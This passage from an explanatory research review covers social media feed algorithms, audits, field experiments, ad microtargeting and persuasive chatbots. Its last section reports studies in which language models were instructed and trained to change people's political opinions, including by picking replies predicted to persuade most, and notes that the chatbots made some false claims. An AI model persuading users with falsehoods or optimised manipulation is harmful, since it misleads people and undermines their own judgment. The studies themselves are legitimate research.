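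Users could also tell the algorithm directly what to promote. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this with the same 19 values. A language model labels the values in each post, and the system scores the post by the weights the user gives those values. In the first experiment, 141 people answered a questionnaire about values, which determined the weights. In the second, 250 people set the weights with sliders and watched their own X feeds change.

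Participants then saw the re-ranked feed and X's original, without labels, and had to say which was which. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report that participants were right 72.6% of the time when one value was active and 61.5% when several were. Guessing would give 50%. A user who adjusts many sliders may therefore struggle to tell whether the changes had any effect.

The re-ranked feeds ordered posts almost independently of X's ranking. Across 188 of them, Kendall's τ, which measures how often two rankings put pairs of posts in the same order, averaged 0.06. This means that the two feeds agreed on about 53% of pairs. According to the project's website, current algorithms "fundamentally do not reflect users' desired values". The near-zero figure suggests that X ranks posts largely without regard to those values. It doesn't show that the new feed is better, because people also want posts to be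 funny, recent or from a close friend, and the test asked them to recognise the feed that matched their values rather than choose the one they would use. Epstein, who worked on both projects, warns in Stanford HAI's article that re-ranking by values could produce feeds that only echo personal tastes.

### Demand for extreme videos on YouTube

Audits of YouTube have put more of the responsibility on viewers. Critics have long argued that its recommendations lead people down a "rabbit hole" to extremist videos, and *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022) found that six of seven earlier studies on the subject implicated the recommender. Later research that tracked real viewers complicates this account.

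Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos*, used a browser extension to record what people watched and what YouTube recommended to them. Extremist channels accounted for 0.5% of views, and "alternative" channels, a broader category on the political fringe, for 3%. People mostly reached these videos through channels they already subscribed to or links on other websites. Viewers of these videos tended to have hostile attitudes towards women, which suggests that they sought out content that suited them.

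When someone was watching a video from an extremist channel, 54.3% of the recommendations YouTube showed led to alternative or extremist channels. Those channels accounted for 73.8% of the recommendations that viewers followed, so viewers were more likely to follow recommendations for them than for other channels.

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts ("sock puppets") to test whether recommendations become steadily more extreme. They gave the accounts different political leanings and had them follow trails of recommended videos. On a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), recommendations for the most left-wing accounts moved from −0.75 to −0.79 along the trail, and those for the most right-wing accounts moved from +0.77 to +0.79.

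These shifts are tiny, but the accounts started near the ends of the scale, so the results reveal little about how a moderate viewer might reach either end. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) points out that evidence about subscriptions doesn't rule out that a recommendation first introduced the viewer to the channel. Someone who subscribes after watching three recommended videos will later be counted as a subscriber who sought the channel out.

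The chronological baseline has the same problem. People are more likely to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them, but audits treat the accounts a user follows as the user's own choice. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2026), a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users, found that people assemble the news sources they follow largely passively. If the algorithm has already shaped whom people follow, comparing its picks with a chronological feed will probably understate its total influence.

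### What stated preferences are worth

When asked about feeds in general, 46% of Americans prefer chronological ones and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, according to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* (2026). Among the heaviest users, 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% prefer algorithmic ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report on what appears to be the same survey, suggests that frequent users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it.

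A single survey can't establish that change of preference, though it would be important. People who enjoy algorithmic feeds may use social media more for that reason. Age could also explain much of the pattern. In January 2025, YouGov found that 51% of adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds, compared with 16% of older adults. The younger group was more than three times as likely to spend at least five hours a day on social media.

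The answers also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans to judge each type of feed separately, and 76% said chronological feeds were a good idea and 48% said algorithmic feeds were. The two figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% approved of both. Many people who name a favourite in the later surveys may not mind the alternative.

Survey respondents judged a rule for ordering posts, whereas people in the Twitter audit rated particular tweets. This may explain why the surveys also seem to contradict the audit, in which people rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones. Someone may prefer newest-first because it is predictable, or because it shows when they have caught up, and still enjoy the algorithm's ten tweets a little more. The head of Instagram disagrees with most of the public, according to *Instagram chief thinks a chronological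 feed is 'much worse'* (Schoon, 2026). He gave his view as Australia was preparing to let users opt out of algorithmic feeds.

Stated preferences are more useful if they predict more than people's other opinions. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they wanted to want. People were more likely to choose recommendations of the first kind and enjoyed them more, but felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

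This result helps interpret the case of the person who asks for documentaries and watches football. Recommendations that followed people's requests made them more willing to pay, which would be surprising if the requests were only flattering self-descriptions. The result also gives companies a reason to care about stated preferences, although people's intentions to pay and return may be as unreliable as their other intentions. The enjoyment matters too, because a feed that served only ideals would give people less of the pleasure they came for.

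Ratings of particular posts are probably more informative than opinions about algorithms, because people know exactly what they are judging. But participants in these audits gave up nothing to get the feed they said they wanted, while people in the screen-time experiments gave up money to keep their time limits. An audit could use the same method by letting participants pay a small sum to keep one of the feeds for a month.

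### Why an audit cannot show lasting change

An audit describes a feed and a user at one moment. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt about their political opponents immediately after each tweet, so their audit doesn't show whether the extra dislike faded within hours or built up over years. Experiments that measured political attitudes weeks after changing people's feeds have had mixed results.

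Long use of a feed may also have shaped users' answers about their values. Nobody measured their values before they joined, so neither a high nor a low correlation between a feed and its user's values shows how much the feed has changed those values.

Repeating the audit a year later would show whether the user's answers had changed, but not why. An election, a new job or new friends could have changed them as easily as the feed could. Only an experiment that assigns feeds at random can separate the feed's effect from these other causes.

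## Field experiments that switch or reorder feeds

Facebook could assign feeds at random early on because it controls what its users see. Outside researchers have since done this without a company's help, by paying people to change a setting or by giving them a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear.

### Early experiments at Facebook

On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook put a message encouraging people to vote at the top of the feeds of about 60 million American adults. It included an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 other users saw the message without any friends' faces, and about 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues checked public voting records for 6.3 million users (*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, 2012). Turnout was 0.39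 percentage points higher among users who saw friends' faces than among those who saw no message, with a confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.72 points. The message without faces made no measurable difference to turnout.

Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes: 60,000 from people who saw it and 280,000 from people whose friends or family saw it. The 280,000 figure is less certain because it multiplies a small effect per close friend (0.22 percentage points) by a very large number of friendships, and chance alone could have produced an effect of up to 0.17 points. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017).

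In another early experiment, Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some posts containing negative words from another for a week in January 2012. Each of these posts had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being left out whenever the feed loaded, depending on the user. Facebook also hid a similar share of posts at random from control groups. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock then counted the emotional words that the 689,003 users wrote in their own posts (*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014).

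Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per 1,000, an effect of 0.02 SD, and slightly more negative words. Users who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite. An effect this small would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 51st percentile, and detecting it requires a very large sample. The standard error is about 0.004 SD with 155,000 people in each group, but it would be about 0.045 SD, more than twice the effect, with 1,000 in each.

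Kramer and colleagues measured what people posted, which may differ from how people felt, and concluded that moods spread through the feed. Someone whose friends all seem gloomy may hold off on posting holiday photos without feeling gloomy themselves. Users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words, so the change to their feeds affected how much they wrote as well as what they said.

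Facebook had not asked these users whether they wanted to take part, and relied on their acceptance of its data policy. After a public controversy, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, published an expression of concern. He wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research consent, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles behind them. Most later researchers recruited volunteers, so their samples were smaller and their participants may differ from other users.

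### The 2020 election study

Academics and Meta ran a much more ambitious set of experiments around the 2020 US election. One of them, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds and left the others with the usual ranked ones. More than 20,000 users of each platform took part in the three-month study.

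People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and slurs, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

Guess and colleagues found that none of this had a significant effect on *issue polarisation*, the distance between the two sides' views on policy, or on *affective polarisation*, how much people like their own side and dislike the other. Political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly either. Two companion experiments, one that removed reshared posts and one that reduced posts from politically like-minded sources, also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

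In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues criticized the comparison because Meta had made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the control group's ranked feeds, so readers might have wrongly concluded that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does. The researchers who ran the Meta study defended their findings.

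Both sides can be right. The random assignment gives a fair comparison between a chronological feed and the algorithm Meta used in those months, but it can't show how a chronological feed compares with the algorithm Meta used before or afterwards. The criticism matters more for the finding about untrustworthy content than for the null results on attitudes. The emergency measures probably widened the gap in misinformation between the two feeds by cleaning up the ranked one, and even then people's attitudes did not measurably differ.

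Another limitation is that the participants whom the researchers switched to a chronological feed had already been using Meta's algorithm, often for years. If it had influenced them, that influence may have lasted into the experiment.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let its users choose between a ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. This allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, to test the effects of switching the algorithm on and off without the company's cooperation. The polling firm YouGov recruited active American users in July 2023, and 4,965 of them completed surveys at the start and end of the experiment. At the start, 76% used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, regardless of their previous feed, and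 paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

This created two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the ranked feed. Of the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed. The table gives intention-to-treat effects in standard deviations, each compared with people who started on the same feed and kept it.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
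|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All political views combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every result in the first column except the last row is statistically significant, and no result in the second column is. The effect on all political views combined would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile, with a plausible range from the 52nd to the 58th (0.04 to 0.21 SD).

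People who switched the algorithm on were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime (42.5% compared with 37.8%). About 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of the chronological group. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively, and 5.2 points less likely to cut back their use of X.

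The direction of the change matches what the algorithm showed people, since it favoured conservative posts and also favoured political activists over news organisations. The effects appeared among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved, but Gauthier and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to test such differences reliably.

The algorithm changed people's views on current events but did not make them more Republican or more hostile to the other side. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty and feelings about the parties are harder to change than views on current events. This is plausible, because someone who has voted for the same party for thirty years may still have no firm opinion about a recent indictment.

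### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right, but switching it off did not move people back to the left. The difference is too large to be due to chance. The margin of error for switching off extends to a leftward shift of only about 0.03 SD, a quarter of the rightward shift from switching on.

Gauthier and colleagues explain this by the ranked feed's influence on which accounts people follow. For example, a user of the ranked feed might see a few posts by a conservative activist, enjoy them and follow the account. If the user later changes to the chronological feed, the activist's posts will still appear there.

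The researchers collected lists of followed accounts from 2,387 participants. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. The increase in follows of activist accounts came entirely from conservative ones. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

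After the seven weeks, Gauthier and colleagues also used a browser extension to record what participants' chronological feeds would show. For people who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%. The extension had found no such difference before the experiment. Only 599 participants ran it at the end, and most of them had started on the ranked feed, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

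The explanation fits the evidence, but nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The researchers showed that people's chronological feeds had changed, but they did not test whether the new opinions would last if people went back to those feeds.

The other gap is that all the evidence that switching the algorithm on changes views comes from the 24% of participants who had left X's default. They were slightly older than the rest, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and more likely to use X for news. The results stayed similar when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences. But people who choose to switch an algorithm off may also differ in ways that a survey doesn't record, such as their desire for control, and may react more or less strongly than others when paid to go back. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this and say that followed accounts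 *help* explain the asymmetry. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary by one of the researchers' own universities, says without this caution that they explain it.

People who had chosen the chronological feed were already using X. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán notes that the study gives no information about how the algorithm would affect somebody new to the platform. Most users first encounter the algorithm when they follow few accounts and have no habits on the site.

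### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching from one feed to another changes thousands of posts in many ways at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one kind of post. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American users of X, all Democrats or Republicans, who installed a browser extension that intercepted their ranked feed. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension acted on posts that showed at least four signs. Such posts had made up about 11% of participants' feeds.

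After three days without changes, the researchers ran two experiments at the same time for a week. In the first, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for half the participants. In the second, it added about 11 such posts a day to the feeds of half the participants, choosing posts that agreed with their politics. The remaining participants in each experiment kept their usual feeds. Short surveys appeared among the posts, and everyone answered a longer one the day after the experiment ended. The table compares each treated group with its control group, and all ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

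| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, a day later | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, while scrolling | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Both next-day effects on warmth only just reached statistical significance. The first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points, and the second from 0.2 to 4.8. But the two experiments moved warmth in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Also, 74% of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience, which means few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

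Piccardi and colleagues point out that Americans' feelings towards the other party usually take about three years to change this much. The comparison conveys the size of the change, but the national trend has lasted for decades. The researchers checked participants' feelings only one day after the experiment, when the groups no longer differed significantly in the emotions they reported.

The two experiments had similar effects on warmth even though one cut exposure by 91% and the other raised it by only 23%. Chance could explain this, since both margins of error are wide. It may also be because the added posts all took the participant's own side. An angry post about the other party by someone the participant agrees with may reduce warmth more than an attack on the participant's own party.

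Neither change had a statistically significant effect on time spent, likes, reposts or replies. Piccardi and colleagues infer that a platform could demote hostile posts with little loss of engagement, but their data don't establish this. Participants who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group. Likes also rose with more hostile posts and fell with fewer. The trial was too small to distinguish a doubling of reposts from chance, so it can't rule out a loss of engagement that would matter to a company.

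### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Researchers can change video recommendations without a company's help by building their own site. Naijia Liu and colleagues did this for the four experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which had nearly 9,000 participants. Their site looked like YouTube and offered real YouTube videos. They altered the mix of YouTube's actual recommendations so that some people could choose from a balanced selection and others from one that leaned heavily to one side. The site also let them record what people chose.

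Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on people's policy views. This is strong evidence against a large, immediate effect but much weaker evidence against a gradual one, because participants used the site only briefly, a limitation that Liu and colleagues stress.

Biased search results had a much larger effect in Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson's experiments, probably in part because the experiments concerned unfamiliar Australian politicians, while most Americans already have opinions on the policies their own parties argue over.

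### A bedtime reminder that increased late-night viewing

In all the experiments on politics, researchers changed the feed and measured the users. The algorithm can also respond to such a change, because it learns from what users do next. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a platform that seems to have discovered this by accident.

In spring 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign against late-night viewing. It asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips, each under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly chose 10% of its users and, for about a week, raised the score of these clips in their feeds:

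score = usual score + b

The bonus b applied only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only until the user had received one of the clips, so the campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos the app offers a typical user in a day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others.

Late-night use *rose* by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the campaign. These effects are small in standard deviations (0.06 and 0.02) because people differ so much in how long they watch. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six more weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

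Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, so the effect on those who received one must have been much larger than the average effect. Luo and colleagues put the increase in recipients' late-night use at 93%, but they divided the extra viewing by the average for all users, a third of whom never opened the app at night during the campaign. Recipients were already watching late at night, so the increase relative to their own habits must have been smaller.

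Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign retrained the recommender. Before the campaign, the system rarely showed celebrity clips to some users who would have liked them, so it had little data on their interest. The reminders prompted those users to react, and the system adjusted their feeds. Unlike a reminder from a favourite comedian, the break reminders in Kleinberg and colleagues' model give users no enjoyment.

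The researchers inferred the retraining from changes in the feeds, because they could not observe it directly. In the eight weeks after the campaign, videos about games took up a 3.9% larger share of feeds than in the control group, and videos about books took up a 2.4% smaller share. The topics that gained most were generally the ones already common in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos. The campaign's change to the ranking did not affect live broadcasts, and viewing of them stayed the same. If the celebrities had simply made people fonder of the app, live viewing would probably have risen too.

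The time of day could also explain some of this evidence, because the platform's scoring takes it into account. If the reminders kept people awake, and people prefer games to books at 3 a.m., their feeds would contain more games even if the system had learned nothing new about their tastes. People might also have kept staying up later after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns rather than change the mix across 38 subjects, but a habit of watching at a new hour might well change it.

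Under either explanation, a test that ended with the campaign would have missed most of the extra viewing. The experiment also didn't measure whether people were glad they had watched more. The recommender may have found videos that these users enjoyed more, or it may have become better at keeping them awake when they were tired.

### Fitting the results together

The studies of Meta and X conflict less than they appear to when we compare the same change in each. Guess and colleagues took people off an algorithm they were already using and found no change in their attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found the same when they took people off X's algorithm, in a larger group than the one they switched onto it. In reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi therefore calls the X findings complementary to the earlier ones rather than contradictory,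 though he emphasises the differences between the platforms.

Trials in which people deactivated Facebook also fit the explanation based on followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues note that a 2018 trial reduced political polarisation. Another, in 2020, reduced reported support for Trump, although the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who deactivate Facebook lose both the ranking and the posts from accounts the ranking led them to follow, while people who only change the feed setting lose just the ranking.

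Polarisation is the gap between two sides, so a feed that moved both sides slightly to the right would not widen it. The Meta researchers found no effect on polarisation, and this doesn't contradict a rightward shift on X. However, they also found no effect on other key attitudes.

The findings on feelings towards the other party are harder to reconcile. Piccardi and colleagues changed these feelings within a week, but seven weeks of X's own algorithm did not. One likely reason is that chronological feeds also contain plenty of hostility. Milli and colleagues found it in 38% of political tweets in chronological feeds, compared with 46% in ranked feeds. Switching feeds therefore changes the proportion of hostile posts far less than removing nine-tenths of the most hostile ones does.

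This can't be the whole answer, because an increase from 38% to 46% is about as large, in relative terms, as the 23% increase that cooled people's feelings in Piccardi and colleagues' second experiment. That experiment took place during a presidential campaign, selected people with political feeds and added only posts that took the participant's side, any of which could have strengthened the effect. The effect also only just reached significance, so it may have been smaller than it appeared. Gauthier and colleagues, meanwhile, combined feelings about the parties with party loyalty into one index, which could hide a small change in either.

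Nobody has yet run the reverse of the Meta experiment, switching Facebook's algorithm on for people who had been using the site without it. Few such people exist, so researchers would probably need to assign feeds to new users when they sign up, which requires the company's help. Milli and colleagues write that trials like Meta's also leave out any effect that ranking has on what people choose to post.

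There is even less evidence on how long the effects last. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people at the end of the seven weeks, and Piccardi and colleagues did so a day after their experiment ended. The follow-up to the Chinese campaign lasted eight weeks, but it recorded what people watched and for how long, and nobody asked them what they wanted.

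## Experiments on targeted advertising and persuasive chatbots

A feed chooses among posts that other people have written, whereas advertisers can write a different message for each kind of person, and a chatbot can adjust its argument to every reply. In most experiments so far, using personal data has made messages only a little more persuasive, although many people fear that such systems will find and exploit each person's weak points. Chatbots still seem to change opinions more than adverts do, largely by making many factual claims, some of them false.

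### Adverts matched to personality

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, did much to spread fear of political microtargeting. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024) recounts how its chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted the company's supposed success in 2016 at inferring voters' personalities from their online behaviour and writing messages to suit them. This was a sales pitch, and so weak evidence that the method worked. The company folded in 2018 after several countries opened investigations.

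Better evidence came in 2017 from Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and two colleagues, who ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted people who had "liked" things associated with a particular trait. One campaign, for a beauty retailer, reached about 3.1 million women. The researchers wrote some adverts for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. Women who saw an advert that matched their presumed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched one.

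In another campaign, the researchers advertised a puzzle game to people whose likes suggested introversion. The company's usual advert emphasized intense action, while the researchers' version described a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the calmer advert was 1.3 times as likely to get a click and 1.2 times as likely to lead to a purchase. Across the three campaigns, matching adverts to personality raised clicks by up to 40% and purchases by up to 50%.

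These are relative increases in very rare events. The beauty campaign led to 390 purchases, or about 12 for every 100,000 women reached. If the matched and mismatched groups were the same size, there were about 15 purchases per 100,000 women in the matched group and 10 in the mismatched group. That difference may still have been worthwhile for the retailer.

In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the adverts' wording might not explain even this difference. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's delivery algorithm selects which members of that audience see each advert, favouring people predicted to respond. Two adverts aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people.

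Suppose keen shoppers buy at a rate of 20 per 100,000 whichever advert they see, and everyone else buys at a rate of 5 per 100,000. If 70% of the extraverts who see the matching advert are keen shoppers, that advert will produce 15.5 purchases per 100,000. If only 40% of the extraverts who see the other advert are keen shoppers, it will produce 11. The matching advert will appear to work 41% better, even though the wording had no effect on whether anyone bought.

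In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and her co-authors agreed that delivery algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that they were unlikely to explain these results. The beauty campaign partly supports them, because each advert did better with the audience it was matched to. The algorithm could have produced this pattern without any effect of matching only if it had found keener shoppers among extraverts for one advert and among introverts for the other. The puzzle campaign is weaker evidence because it had only one audience, so the calmer advert may have been better for everyone. In *Reply to Sharp et al*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2018) also rejected another group's argument that their findings counted against psychological targeting.

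The same problem affects many tests on advertising platforms. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes a study that demonstrated uneven delivery in a real test. It advises companies to keep using these tests if they only want to predict which advert will do best on the same platform with the same settings. A company can profit from the combined effect of the advert and the algorithm without separating them. But to find out whether matching a message to a personality makes it more persuasive, researchers have to separate them by ensuring that the same kinds of people see both adverts.

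### Political adverts

Political advertising has small effects on average. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives a realistic estimate of less than one percentage point of vote choice. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published 59 survey experiments in which 34,000 Americans watched campaign adverts, mostly from the 2016 presidential race. The adverts shifted vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, and the effect varied little by message, sponsor or viewer. If everyone responds to an advert in much the same way, a campaign gains little by choosing who sees it.

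In a larger trial, reported in 2023, Minali Aggarwal and colleagues measured how an $8.9 million online advertising campaign against Donald Trump affected turnout. The campaign ran for eight months in five battleground states before the 2020 election. The trial included almost 2 million voters, some of whom the campaign left out at random. The adverts had no clear effect on overall turnout. They seem to have raised it by 0.4 percentage points among likely supporters of Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among likely Trump supporters, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

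In the same year, academics and Meta tested the reverse by removing political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks before the election. The trials included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, and were part of the collaboration that produced the chronological-feed experiment. In 2025, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues reported that removing the adverts had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, opinions of the candidates, campaign donations, turnout or belief in the election's legitimacy.

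The result shows that targeted advertising on these two platforms in 2020, as campaigns used it, made little difference to the people who saw it. It doesn't rule out that targeted adverts can persuade people, because the campaigns aimed most of their presidential adverts at their own supporters, and adverts asking for money were the most common kind. People in the trial could also still see political adverts on television and other websites.

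How much campaigns gain from better targeting, if anything, depends on whether different people respond best to different adverts. Suppose an audience has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. One advert moves Democrats by 5 points and Republicans by 2, and another moves Democrats by 2 and Republicans by 4. If a campaign shows everybody the first advert, the average effect is 3.5 points. If it shows each party the advert that works better on it, the average rises to 4.5, a gain of 29%. If both parties responded best to the first advert, targeting would add nothing.

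In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues measured how much targeting adds to the persuasive effect of political adverts. They tested a set of adverts on one group of Americans, used machine learning to predict which advert would work best on whom, and then tried the targeted adverts on new participants. They compared targeting with two simpler strategies, including showing everyone the single best advert. When all the adverts concerned the same policy, targeting increased the persuasive effect by an average of 70% or more. But this advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies, and they found no evidence that using more than one personal characteristic helped. The advantage was also smaller when they used targeting to choose which policy to talk about.

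A 70% gain would raise an effect of 1 point to only 1.7 points. If one basic fact about a voter is enough to achieve that gain, a campaign doesn't seem to need a detailed psychological profile.

There is also some evidence that political adverts are more persuasive when they match the reader's personality. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* found this in four studies, and found that AI could write the matched adverts automatically. Telling people about the targeting may not protect them. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* tested a pop-up warning that appeared when a political message fitted the reader's personality suspiciously well, and the matched messages remained more persuasive. Warnings about biased search results likewise failed to remove the results' effect, though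 they did reduce it.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared several possible sources of a chatbot's influence in three experiments with 76,977 British adults in total. Each participant discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted about 9 minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

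Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An effect of 10 points means that the average rating rose 10 points more than in a control group, not that 10% of people changed sides.

The average effect was 9.4 points, and 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. The table shows how much each change to the chatbot added.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
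|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size to the old one | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies by their predicted effect, in open-source models | 2.3 |
| The same method in leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

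The gain from computing power comes from a trend across all the models. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among the leading companies' own models, which differ in many other ways. The two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed mainly in their *post-training*, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. This difference affected persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in computing power would, according to the trend.

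Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They first trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this made no clear difference. Their second method, which worked better, used a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

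This method resembles engagement-based ranking, but it uses predicted changes of opinion instead of predicted clicks. It raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. A group that can't afford to build a leading model could therefore still build a persuasive one.

Each chatbot also received one of eight prompts. One told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The others named a technique, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The prompt to use facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for the prompt that named no technique.

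The researchers estimate that combining the best choices of model, training, prompt and personalisation would produce an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. However, these estimates are based on paid participants who agreed to a conversation.

### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

Opinions about candidates might be harder to change than opinions about policies. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025. Participants talked with a chatbot that argued for a randomly chosen candidate, and they rated the candidates before and after the conversation. They knew they were talking to an AI and, according to Nature Asia (2025), that it would try to persuade them.

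In an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans about two months before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump according to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, but 2.3 points according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Waldron writes that the effect on Trump voters was about four times that of traditional adverts tested in 2016 and 2020.

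Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposing voters' attitudes and voting intentions by about 10 points. The largest shift came in a smaller American experiment of about 500 people, who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Familiarity may explain part of this pattern, since most Americans had heard a great deal about Donald Trump by the autumn of 2024, while few people in Massachusetts probably had fixed opinions about psychedelics.

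The American participants exchanged only three rounds of messages with the chatbot. Conversations about policy changed opinions more than conversations about the candidates' personalities did. Chatbots also had more influence on a candidate's opponents than on existing supporters.

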